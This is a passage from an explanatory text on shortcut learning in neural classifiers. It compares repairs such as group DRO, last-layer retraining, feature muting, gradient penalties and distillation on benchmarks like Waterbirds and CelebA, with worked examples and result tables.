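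| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the same four numbers but pairs them with the wrong groups. Only the pairing above fits both the 95% split and Sagawa and colleagues' statement that waterbirds on land are the smallest group.

A rule that uses only the background, predicting "waterbird" whenever there is water, is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 pictures, or 95.0%. It is wrong on the other 240, which make up the two minority groups, so its worst-group accuracy (its lowest accuracy in any group) is 0%.

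In standard training, the 56 waterbirds on land account for 1.2% of the average loss. To give each group a quarter of the total, a developer multiplies the weight of each waterbird on land by 21.4 and that of each landbird on land by 0.34. The background rule is then right on half of the weighted examples. Reweighting makes bird type independent of background, as background swapping does, but it reuses the same 56 pictures of waterbirds on land instead of adding new ones.

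Balancing the 3,682 landbirds against the 1,113 waterbirds is not enough, because the background still matches the bird 95% of the time when both classes have equal weight. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that common ways of balancing classes can even lower worst-group accuracy as training goes on.

### Training for the worst group

*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the group that is doing worst:

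min over w of max over g of L_g(w)

Here w is the network's weights and L_g is the average loss on the training pictures in group g. In practice the algorithm trains on all groups at once and counts those whose losses have been high more heavily. It needs a group label for every training picture, but not for the pictures the network classifies later.

Suppose one classifier relies on the background, with a loss of 0.05 when the background matches the bird and 3 when it doesn't. Another relies on the bird and has a loss of 0.25 in every group. On the Waterbirds training set, the background classifier has the lower average loss, 0.20 against 0.25, so standard training selects it. Group DRO compares their worst-group losses, 3 against 0.25, and selects the bird classifier.

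This objective can fail when a large network memorises the exceptions. Once every training picture has a loss near zero, so does the worst group, and group DRO has nothing left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues found that the method works much better when something keeps the network from fitting the training set perfectly. One way is to stop training early, which on the two image tasks meant after a single pass through the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new examples.

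| Data | Standard, full training | Group DRO, full training | Standard, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA (blond or dark hair) | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI (text) | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

In MultiNLI, a text classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are a shortcut because they are common in contradictions. Stopping early hurts standard training on the image tasks, presumably because the network has learned the majority groups by then but has not yet memorised the exceptions. Penalising large weights 10,000 times more strongly than usual had a similar effect on Waterbirds, where group DRO reached 84.6% and standard training 21.3%.

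Small groups still lose more accuracy between training and testing. With the strong penalty, accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of pictures in the group and C is a constant. With C = 1, this adds 0.13 for waterbirds on land and 0.02 for landbirds on land, so training emphasizes the small group for longer.

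The group labels don't have to match the shortcut exactly. On CelebA, where gender is the shortcut for hair colour, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for standard training with the same penalty.

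Wrong labels are a more serious problem. *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (2023) found that group-robust training is sensitive to even a small fraction of them. This may be because a few wrong labels can make up much of a small group. In Waterbirds, if 1% of the landbirds on land were labeled "waterbird", they would add 35 pictures to the group of 56 waterbirds on land, and the method would give all of them a large weight.

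### Finding the exceptions without group labels

Several methods try to infer which pictures are exceptions. Just Train Twice trains one network, treats the pictures that network gets wrong as likely exceptions, and gives them more weight when training a second network. This works only if the first network has learned the shortcut and not much else.

Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, ensure this by making the initial network very small. They reason that a hard problem is unlikely to have a trivial solution, so anything a trivial network can learn is suspect. Their small network has one convolutional layer with four filters and no nonlinear units, followed by a classification layer. After training it, they give each picture the weight

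wᵢ = 1 − p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where p is the probability that the small network assigns to the correct label. They then train a large network from scratch, multiplying each picture's loss by its weight and dividing by the sum of the weights in the batch.

Suppose 30% of the pictures contain a coloured mark that reveals the class, and the small network is 98% confident on those and 60% confident on the rest. The weights are 0.02 and 0.4, so the marked pictures have only about 2% of the total weight, and learning the mark does little to reduce the large network's weighted loss.

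Dagaev and colleagues tested the method on all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with a shortcut in 30% of the pictures. The shortcut was either a line of three red or blue pixels in a corner or a faint pattern of noise over the whole picture. After ordinary training, the large network did well when the shortcut matched the picture's class and poorly when it matched the other class. After weighted training, its accuracy was about the same whether the shortcut matched the right class, matched the wrong one or was absent.

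The small size of the initial network mattered. A simple classifier given only the small network's weights could tell whether a picture contained the coloured line 91.5% of the time. With a large network's weights, its accuracy was 70.0%, the same as always answering "no line". The large network had learned nearly everything, so its confidence no longer separated shortcuts from objects.

High accuracy from a small network can also be a sign that the data contain a shortcut. Dagaev and colleagues gave each of the 200 classes in Tiny ImageNet its own texture. Their small network reached 70.1% accuracy on these pictures, but only 8.5% when trained and tested on ordinary ones. A larger network trained on the textured pictures reached 88.0% on them and 0.5% on ordinary photographs. High accuracy from a small network doesn't prove that there is a shortcut, though, since a similarly simple classifier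 gets 90.8% on ordinary handwritten digits.

These tests were also fairly easy. Seventy per cent of the pictures had no shortcut, whereas every Waterbirds picture has a background and only 5% of the backgrounds mislead. The right size for the small network is also hard to choose. Weighting helped less for classes that are easy to tell apart, such as frogs and ships, perhaps because even the small network learned something about the objects. But a shortcut may be too complicated for a small network to learn. *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* reports that methods for inferring groups struggle with subtler shortcuts.

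### Refitting the last layer

Reweighting from the start may be unnecessary if the network already computes the semantic feature and merely gives it too little influence. The last layer of a classifier adds up the features zⱼ from the layers before it:

score = Σⱼ aⱼ zⱼ

Suppose a bird feature and a background feature are each +1 for "water" and −1 for "land", with weights of 1 and 2 respectively. A waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird. Setting the background weight to 0 raises the score to +1 without changing anything else in the network.

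Kirichenko and colleagues looked for such unused features by testing networks on birds against plain grey. The networks had first learned to classify ImageNet photographs and then trained on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird more or less often. The table shows worst-group accuracy:

| Background matches in training | Land and water backgrounds | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
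| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network that had never seen an exception recognised the birds almost as well as the one trained on balanced data. It failed only when the background was misleading.

Kirichenko and colleagues repair such a network by discarding its last layer and fitting a new one on data with the same number of pictures from each group. They repeat this with ten random balanced subsets and average the results. A penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. In 2022 this approach matched methods that need much more computation. The table again shows worst-group accuracy.

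| Method | Where it uses group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Nowhere | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| Group DRO | Training and tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | Refitting and tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, since the background does help on typical pictures.

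Last-layer retraining has an advantage in the Waterbirds comparison because it refits on the validation set, which Sagawa and colleagues built with each kind of bird split equally between land and water. From the proportions they give, that set should contain roughly 140 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the whole training set. A developer who held out part of an ordinary, skewed dataset would have far fewer.

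The method also requires the trained network to represent the semantic feature already. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten digit above a harder picture, using networks without pretraining. When the harder picture was a photograph of a car or truck, they could not recover its class well from the network's features if the digit had always matched the label in training, but they could if the digit had been wrong in 1% of the training images. A few exceptions in the original training data may therefore matter a great deal, even if the network appears to ignore them.

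Refitting the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on stylised images only partly corrected its reliance on texture. Its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, much less than it does with training on such images from the start. Kirichenko and colleagues also measured the most accurate network from the Stylized-ImageNet study, which was trained on ordinary photographs in its final stage. Its shape bias was 20.5%, so the final stage had undone the shift towards shape, at least on this measure.

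### Removing the shortcut from the features

Refitting the last layer can lower a feature's weight but cannot split a feature that mixes the bird with the background. If one neuron responds to "bill plus water" and another to "bill minus water", switching off either one removes information about the bill. Adding their responses cancels the water and keeps the bill, so the two can be separated by combining neurons, though not by deleting them.

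*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) introduced a *neuron spurious score*, which measures how strongly each neuron depends on the shortcut. It found that networks only partly separate shortcuts from other features, and that how well they do so depends on the architecture. Deleting high-scoring neurons may therefore work on one network and damage another.

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to unmix the neurons. It is a small network that turns a list of neuron activations into a longer list, most of whose entries are close to zero, and then reconstructs the original activations from it. Its training loss has two parts:

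loss = average of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |hⱼ| ]

Here x is the original list, x̂ the reconstruction and h the longer list in between. The squared distance keeps the information, and the penalty λ discourages the use of many entries at once. Ideally, each entry will then stand for one recognisable thing, such as water.

In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) used this method to repair a trained network. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer just before the final one and correlated each entry of the longer list that it produces with the presence of the shortcut. They then zeroed the 1% of entries with the highest correlations, reconstructed the activations and passed them to the unchanged final layer.

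One test used photographs of skin tumours, with coloured bandages in half of the benign cases and 0.5% of the malignant ones. The table shows worst-group accuracy with 25 or 200 labelled photographs per group. "Muting" means setting the entries to zero, and "refit" means last-layer retraining.

| Network and data | No repair | Refit, 25 | Muting, 25 | Refit, 200 | Muting, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
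| ResNet-50, skin | 33.5% | 20.6% | 74.9% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 78.4% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 83.6% |
| AlexNet, skin | 38.6% | 47.0% | 52.8% | 66.1% | 58.9% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 58.4% | 41.2% | 57.0% | 50.3% |

Muting needed very few labels on ResNet-50, because 25 pictures per group are enough to find a strong correlation but too few to fit a last layer. It worked nearly as well when all the labelled pictures came from one class. On AlexNet, an older network, refitting the last layer did better than muting in three of the four comparisons. AlexNet may mix the shortcut with other features more thoroughly than ResNet-50 does, which would fit the 2025 finding about architectures, but the experiment doesn't test this.

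Another approach is to remove a direction instead of individual entries. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe one such method, P-ClArC. It finds the direction v, of length 1, in which the features of one class shift when the shortcut is present. It then replaces the features a of every picture with

a′ = a − v (v · (a − z))

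where z is the average for pictures without the shortcut. Every picture now has the same value along v, so the later layers can't use that direction to tell pictures apart.

This removes the shortcut without weakening the bird signal only if the bird direction is at right angles to v. If the cosine between the two directions is c, the bird signal shrinks to √(1 − c²) of its original length. It keeps 80% of its length at c = 0.6 but only 31% at c = 0.95, where a network could lose much of its ability to recognise birds. When the features overlap that much, no choice of v avoids this trade-off, although the features may be further apart in a different layer.

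### Finding shortcuts from wrong answers

All of these repairs need someone to label the shortcut. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) instead looks for features shared by pictures of different classes that the network gives the same label. If the network labels both a duck on a lake and a sparrow by a lake "waterbird", the features the two pictures share probably include the water.

ShortcutProbe uses held-out pictures, preferably ones on which the network is confident. For each class it collects the pictures correctly assigned to the class and those wrongly assigned to it. It then searches for K directions, the columns of a matrix A, that preserve this answer. The projection

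P = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

keeps only the part of a picture's features that lies along those directions. The search chooses A so that the last layer still gives the same answer from the projected features alone, with a penalty if they stray too far from the originals.

Finally, the method retrains the last layer to minimise

λ · L_pictures / L_shortcut

where L_pictures is the loss on whole pictures and L_shortcut the loss on their projections. Suppose the two losses start at 0.3 and 0.2, a ratio of 1.5. If retraining raises them to 0.35 and 1.4, the ratio falls to 0.25. The network has become slightly worse on whole pictures but can no longer get the answer from the suspected shortcut.

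Zheng and colleagues report improved robustness on several datasets. The method could also suppress a semantic feature such as shape, because some landbirds are shaped like waterbirds and the network may confuse them. The search can miss the shortcut if it uses too few directions, and it can include irrelevant features if it uses too many.

### Repairing one shortcut and strengthening another

Even correct group labels protect only against the shortcuts they cover. In the Whac-A-Mole study of city and country cars, training with background labels made networks do worse on cars next to unusual objects.

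The group counts show how reweighting can cause this. If the background and the neighbouring object each match the car 95% of the time, independently, then 10,000 city cars divide as follows:

| | Usual object | Unusual object |
|---|---|---|
| Usual background | 9,025 | 475 |
| Unusual background | 475 | 25 |

Balancing the backgrounds gives each of the 500 cars in the lower row 19 times as much weight as each of the 9,500 in the upper row, so the background no longer predicts the class. But the object is still the usual one for 95% of the cars in each row. It therefore predicts the class as well as before, and relying on it is now the easiest way for the network to reduce its loss.

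Balancing all four combinations removes both shortcuts, but it puts a quarter of the weight on 25 pictures. Each further two-valued shortcut doubles the number of groups, and soon some groups have no pictures. *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* found that existing methods had a similar weakness on a collection of ImageNet animals with two different shortcuts. They were not very effective at finding the groups or reducing reliance on the shortcuts.

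### Comparing repairs when exceptions are rare

Delzer and Bender compared five repairs on datasets much smaller than the usual benchmarks. For four tasks, they drew 800 training and 200 validation pictures, with only eight training and two validation pictures in each minority group. A fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, kept its original size and imbalance. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each dataset and applied every repair to the same trained network.

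Besides group DRO, last-layer retraining and P-ClArC, they tested two further methods:

- RR-ClArC leaves the features in place but adds a penalty to the loss when a small movement along the shortcut's direction changes the network's answer.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to change each picture until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the object really belongs to the new class. If it doesn't, the altered picture joins the training set with its original label.

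For example, the generator might darken a watermark on a portrait until the network classifies the face as smiling, although the mouth hasn't changed. The picture then becomes a new exception, an unsmiling face with a dark watermark.

The table shows worst-group accuracy with correct group labels. In the "one class" version of the tumour data, the shortcut predicts the label in only one of the two classes. The last row is the average over all nine dataset versions, including three that the table omits.

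| Task (shortcut) | No repair | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Smiling (watermark) | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Tumour in tissue (hospital's colours) | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
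| Tumour in tissue, one class | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 65.3% | 54.9% | 36.2% |
| Maturity of a follicle (size) | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Average of all nine | 22.3% | 35.8% | 48.4% | 47.9% | 60.5% | 63.4% |

CFKD did best on average, but it failed on one version of the tumour data, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why. Bender is one of CFKD's inventors. The method also had an advantage in this test, because it was the only repair that could use a network trained on balanced data as its teacher, in place of a human expert.

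The older methods were tested under worse conditions than usual. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to correct one that had already memorised most of the exceptions. Last-layer retraining had no held-out pictures, so on the four small tasks it reused 32 training pictures, most of which the network already classified perfectly. Their loss was close to zero, which left little gradient to learn from, much as in gradient starvation. On the follicles, it had 93 pictures per group, of which the network had initially classified only 81.6% correctly, and the repair worked well.

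Delzer and Bender suggest that changing only the last layer may also be too restrictive for simple shortcuts. Their results give a reason to doubt this, because their version of CFKD also fine-tuned only the last layer. On the squares it reached 88.3%, while last-layer retraining reached 4.8% from the same starting network. That network evidently already had the features needed for the task, and last-layer retraining mainly lacked new exceptions to the shortcut.

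*Stable but Wrong* (2026) also found that suitable counterexamples can repair a network. In a CIFAR-10 network that had learned a patch as a shortcut, adding the patch to test pictures that didn't show cars changed 33.5% of the answers, compared with 1.2% for a clean network. Further training on counterexamples reduced the share of changed answers to about 10% and raised accuracy on cars from 48.3% to 80.5%.

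### How much depends on labels used for tuning

Developers often use group labels to choose the settings of a method that trains without them. Kirichenko and colleagues say this of virtually all methods in the field. Just Train Twice, for example, requires the developer to choose when to stop training the initial network and how much weight to give its mistakes. A developer who makes these choices by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation pictures is using the labels to specify which shortcut to remove. Zheng and colleagues make the same point about methods that infer groups.

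Choosing a network by average validation accuracy can favour one that does badly on some groups. In Sagawa and colleagues' early-stopping test on Waterbirds, standard training had higher average accuracy than group DRO (93.8% against 93.2%) but much lower worst-group accuracy (6.7% against 86.0%). They warn that tuning would be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set than with the balanced one they built.

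Delzer and Bender's experiments show how noisy validation accuracy can be when a minority group has few pictures. With two validation pictures in the group, a network can score only 0%, 50% or 100% on it. A network that is right on 20% of the group will get both pictures right 4% of the time, so if 100 unrelated settings each produced a network this poor, about four would look perfect. The problem is worst for methods with many settings. When Delzer and Bender applied P-ClArC to one version of the hair-colour data, validation accuracy was highest with the repair at layer 1, but test accuracy was highest with it at layer 6.

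They also tried to get the group labels automatically with SpRAy, which clusters pictures by their attribution maps. It gave usable labels for only five of the nine versions, and a person usually had to draw the clusters by hand. On the hair-colour data, SpRAy grouped the pictures by background colour instead of gender, and on some of the tumour data it picked out a black bar covering part of a few images. These may have been real shortcuts that nobody had planned to test.

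With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy fell from 32.6% to 12.6% on the smiling task. One of the 20 settings with the highest validation scores would have worked about as well as the best setting with correct labels, but another scored higher on the mislabelled validation pictures. On the follicles, choosing a setting by validation accuracy with these labels worked about as well as picking one at random.

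## Giving the classifier more information than a label

A group label identifies which shortcut a picture contains. Developers can also supply information about the semantic cue, such as where it is in the picture, how a doctor would describe it, or what the class means.

This can settle a choice that the class labels leave open, such as the one between shape and position in the star-and-moon pictures. Suppose training adds a second term, R, that measures how far a rule departs from the extra information, and minimises

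L(w) + λR(w)

If two rules have the same loss, training favors the one with the smaller R. If the shortcut fits the labels better, λ must be large enough for the difference in R to outweigh the difference in loss. For example, suppose a background rule has a loss of 0.1 and an R of 1, while a bird rule has a loss of 0.3 and an R of 0. Training favors the bird rule once λ exceeds 0.2. R doesn't help if it is the same for both rules, which can happen when the extra information only repeats the label in another form.

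### Marking the pixels that should not matter

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) built a small dataset of tiny images in which either of two rules was enough to classify every image. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. The network learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule instead.

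They did this by minimising

−Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ ( Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log pₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ wᵢ²

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, summed over pictures n and classes k, and the last term discourages large weights. In the middle term, Aₙⱼ is 1 if pixel j of picture n should not matter and 0 otherwise. The derivative, called an *input gradient*, measures how much the log probabilities change when that pixel changes slightly. The penalty applies only to irrelevant pixels. It doesn't require large gradients at relevant pixels, because a network can rightly have small gradients there when a picture is far from the border between two classes.

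Only some images need masks. Switching the rule required masks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some of them. Masks can also reduce the number of training images needed. When everything except the corners was off limits, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without masks.

A harder test was Decoy MNIST, in which each handwritten digit has a small grey patch in a random corner. The patch's shade indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. Standard training reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images, while the same network scored 96% on ordinary digits. Penalising the gradients at the patches raised test accuracy to 96%.

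Ross and colleagues raise λ₁ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about equally large. If λ₁ is much larger than that, the network does not learn from the labels and its predictions are no better than chance. Choosing λ₁ by validation accuracy will not work if the validation pictures contain the same shortcut.

"Right for the Right Reasons" also tested the method without human masks. It trained one network, marked the pixels with the largest gradients, and trained another network that had to avoid those pixels. On Decoy MNIST, repeating this once restored normal accuracy, but after several more repeats some networks went back to using the decoy patches. A person still has to examine the networks and decide which one uses the right rule.

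### Can a network pass and still use the cue?

A network can rely on a patch even when the penalty on its input gradient is zero, because the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose the patch has brightness 0.2 in one class and 0.8 in the other. If the network's score is flat around both values and jumps at 0.5, the gradient is zero on every training picture. The penalty is then zero too, even though changing the patch from 0.2 to 0.8 reverses the answer.

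Using log probabilities does block an easier way around the gradient penalty, in which the network keeps relying on a patch but becomes very confident. In a network with two classes, the gradient of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the score, so it almost vanishes at p = 0.9999. The gradient of the summed log probabilities is (1 − 2p) times the gradient of the score, so at the same p it is still almost as large as the score's gradient.

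*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) argues that gradient penalties work only if the network is strongly smoothed to prevent sudden jumps in its output. It proposes training the network instead to give the same answer when an adversary changes only the irrelevant pixels, within a set range. These changes can be large because the pixels contain no part of the object. But when there are many irrelevant pixels, the search for the most damaging change often fails to find it, and the network can keep using some of those pixels. The paper reports its largest gains from combining this training with gradient penalties. *Right for Better Reasons* also objects that input gradients only approximate the decision boundary. It instead constrains influence functions, which estimate how individual training examples affect a network's predictions.

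A more basic limit of a mask is that it specifies where to look but not what to look for. It can exclude a hospital's metal token, but Zech and colleagues found that most other regions of an X-ray can also reveal the hospital. Some of those regions must cover the lungs, which any sensible mask would let the network use.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, found that training with expert masks improved accuracy under distribution shift. However, the improvement was not strongly related to how far the networks' attribution maps moved towards the marked features. Unreliable attribution maps may explain part of this, but the researchers also suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always lie in a specific part of the image.

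### Hiding the evidence that the network uses

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, use attribution without asking a person for masks. Their method divides a picture into regions and looks for those whose removal pushes the network from the right class towards a similar one, such as from goose to coot. It adds regions one at a time, always taking the one that helps most. It then fills them with a mixture of blurred content, coarse content and average colour, and trains on the altered picture X̃ with the original label Y:

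loss(X, Y) + λ · loss(X̃, Y)

If the network has relied on a bird's head, it now has a reason to learn the neck and wings as well.

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, on artistic versions of its classes (ImageNet-R) and on sketches (ImageNet-S). For CLIP, the researchers kept the image encoder fixed and trained only a final layer.

| Network | Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
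| CLIP | Standard | 71.4% | 31.6% | 33.9% |
| CLIP | Hiding regions, simpler version | 72.4% | 34.8% | 35.9% |
| CLIP | Hiding regions, mixed filling | 77.1% | 49.7% | 38.0% |
| ResNet-101 | Standard | 79.0% | 36.8% | 25.7% |
| ResNet-101 | Hiding regions, mixed filling | 78.9% | 38.4% | 26.8% |

Most of CLIP's 18-point gain on ImageNet-R came from how the method fills the regions, and only about three points came from how it chooses them. Blurred and coarse patches may help training wherever they are placed. The ablations compare several attribution methods but don't include randomly chosen regions, which would have tested this.

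Chen and colleagues didn't plant a shortcut, and their method may work poorly against the strongest ones. It keeps an altered picture only if the network's margin falls but its answer stays right. When a network relies on the background alone, hiding the background is likely to change the answer, and the method then discards the picture that would have helped. It also can't tell a watermark from a swan's head, because all its information comes from the network itself.

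### Reports and descriptions

The report a radiologist writes for each X-ray contains much more than a yes or no for each disease. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (Palepu and Beam, 2022) tests whether training on such reports makes a classifier rely less on a planted watermark. Palepu and Beam assigned a symbol to each of five conditions and stamped symbols on 90% of the training X-rays. The symbols matched the patient's conditions in nine out of ten stamped X-rays and stood for the conditions the patient did not have in the rest.

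The researchers trained one ResNet-50 on labels and another, as in CLIP, to match X-rays with their reports. They then fine-tuned both on about 2,200 labelled X-rays without symbols from a different hospital. The table gives the average AUC. An AUC near 0 means that the model ranks almost all positive X-rays below the negative ones.

| Test X-rays | Labels, before fine-tuning | Labels, after | Reports, before fine-tuning | Reports, after |
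|---|---|---|---|---|
| No symbols | 0.872 | 0.814 | 0.686 | 0.804 |
| Symbols on patients with the condition | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.946 | 0.897 |
| Symbols on patients without it | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.165 | 0.648 |

Text alone did not prevent the shortcut. Before fine-tuning, the network trained on reports still followed misleading symbols most of the time, probably because a symbol that reveals the diagnosis also helps the network find the right report. The two networks differed greatly only after fine-tuning, when the one trained on reports largely recovered and the other did not.

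The comparison isn't quite even, because the network trained on reports received a new last layer for fine-tuning, while the other network kept the last layer it had fitted to the symbols. The new X-rays had no symbols, so the fine-tuning loss did little to penalize that layer's response to symbols. Replacing the last layer in both networks would have shown how much of the benefit came from the reports.

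Most image collections have no reports, but a developer can write one description per class. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* tests two ways of using a pretrained language model whose weights stay fixed. Explicit guidance turns each class description into a vector and adds a term to the loss:

(λ/N²) · ‖S_v − S_l‖²

For a batch of N pictures, S_v is a table of how similar the network's features are for each pair of pictures, and S_l is the corresponding table for the descriptions of their classes. If S_v matches S_l, features for a cat and a dog should be more alike than features for a cat and a truck. Implicit guidance passes the picture's features through a block taken from the language model before they reach the classifier, without adding a term to the loss.

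The researchers compared both with standard training of a ResNet-18. In Tinted-CIFAR10, each class has its own colour tint. In Skewed-CelebA, hair colour is a shortcut for gender.

| Test | Standard | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinted-CIFAR10 | 16.5% | 18.2% | 18.5% |
| Skewed-CelebA, overall | 61.3% | 72.1% | 75.9% |
| Skewed-CelebA, women without blond hair | 27.7% | 47.7% | 53.8% |
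| Waterbirds, overall | 62.6% | 64.3% | 65.2% |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |

The gains on CelebA are substantial, but the others are small. A network that classifies one in five waterbirds on land correctly still depends heavily on the background. Last-layer retraining did far better on the worst group, although it used group labels and a different network.

The small gain from explicit guidance on tinted pictures is expected, because the guidance target depends only on the classes of the two pictures. A network that identifies the class from the tint can match that target perfectly. The description may mention wings and a beak, but nothing ties those words to any part of a picture, whereas a radiologist's report describes one particular image. The gain from implicit guidance is harder to explain. Some of it may come from the optimiser, since those networks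 used a different one from the rest.

### A teacher that has not seen the shortcut

A developer can train a "teacher" network on a small set of clean pictures and use its predictions as the extra information, instead of describing the right evidence. In this method, called *distillation*, a "student" network learns to imitate the teacher as well as to predict the labels.

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, trained the teacher on 20% of the data, without the shortcut, and the student on the other 80%, with it. They attached a small classifier, or *probe*, to several layers of each network, so that every such layer gives its own probability of disease. The student minimises

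cross-entropy + Σᵢ D(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the student's prediction at layer i, qᵢ the teacher's, and D the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ. A student that uses an easy marker becomes much more confident than the teacher, and D penalises this.

A simplified calculation shows why matching several layers might help. Suppose the teacher gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 70%, and the student could reach any confidence by using the marker. If the student is trained to match the teacher only at the final output, its total loss is lowest at a confidence of 88%. If it is also trained to match the teacher at five intermediate layers, and those layers would be equally overconfident, the loss is lowest at about 75%, so the student gains much less from using the marker.

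The researchers planted shortcuts in chest X-rays labelled for a collapsed lung. The *sensitivity gap* in the table is the difference between the share of diseased patients the network detects when the shortcut points to the right class and the share it detects when the shortcut points to the wrong one. The AUC is for unaltered X-rays from another hospital. "Clean" is a network trained on the full dataset without planted shortcuts.

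| Planted shortcut | Gap, clean | Gap, standard | Gap, student | AUC, clean | AUC, standard | AUC, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole image | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Square in a fixed place | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Square in a random place | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

These students matched the teacher at five intermediate layers, and matching all 17 gave similar results. When students matched only the teacher's final output, the gap for the fixed square was 0.66. Noise made standard networks overconfident from the earliest layers, while squares did so only in later layers. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut therefore has good reason to match layers at a range of depths.

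The teacher can be small or trained on little data. An AlexNet worked as a teacher for a ResNet-18, and on skin photographs even a teacher trained on 56 pictures reduced the gap considerably. But the teacher does need to be trained on the task. One trained only on ImageNet left a gap of 0.24 for the fixed square.

The teacher must be trained on data without the shortcut, since even rare examples can make the student worse. Boland and colleagues added each shortcut to 5%, 10% or 15% of the diseased patients in the teacher's data and to none of the healthy ones, so even a rare shortcut was a perfect sign of disease when it appeared. A square in a random place did little harm even at 15%. Noise or a square in a fixed place made the student noticeably worse at 5%, which the researchers attribute to the greater availability of these cues. They recommend cleaning the most obvious marks, such as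 treatment devices and hospital logos, from the teacher's data first.

The comparison favours the student in one respect, because standard training used only pictures with the shortcut. The main results don't include a network trained on the clean 20% alone, so it is unclear how much the student gained from the larger, corrupted set. The validation pictures had the shortcut equally in both classes, which helps in deciding when to stop training. In another test, on synthetic brain scans, the validation data had the same bias as the training data, and distillation still narrowed the gap but did not close it.

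### Stating what the class means

A language model that classifies text can read a definition of the class. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to separate Spanish computer code from English prose without telling it what the two classes were. On Spanish prose and English code, the model then classified by language.

They repeated this for 37 features of text, each with two values. The features included language, formality, capital letters, lying and a planted word. The usable pairs gave 663 combinations, each of which they trained in both possible pairings (Spanish code against English prose, and English code against Spanish prose), for 1,326 contests in all. For each contest they measured the average log-odds by which the classifier favoured feature A over feature B on the two kinds of text it had not seen. They then gave each feature a single strength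 s, so that

margin of A over B ≈ s_A − s_B

This works like a chess rating. If A has a strength of 9 and B has a strength of 4, the predicted margin is 5, which means odds of about 148 to 1 in favour of A's class.

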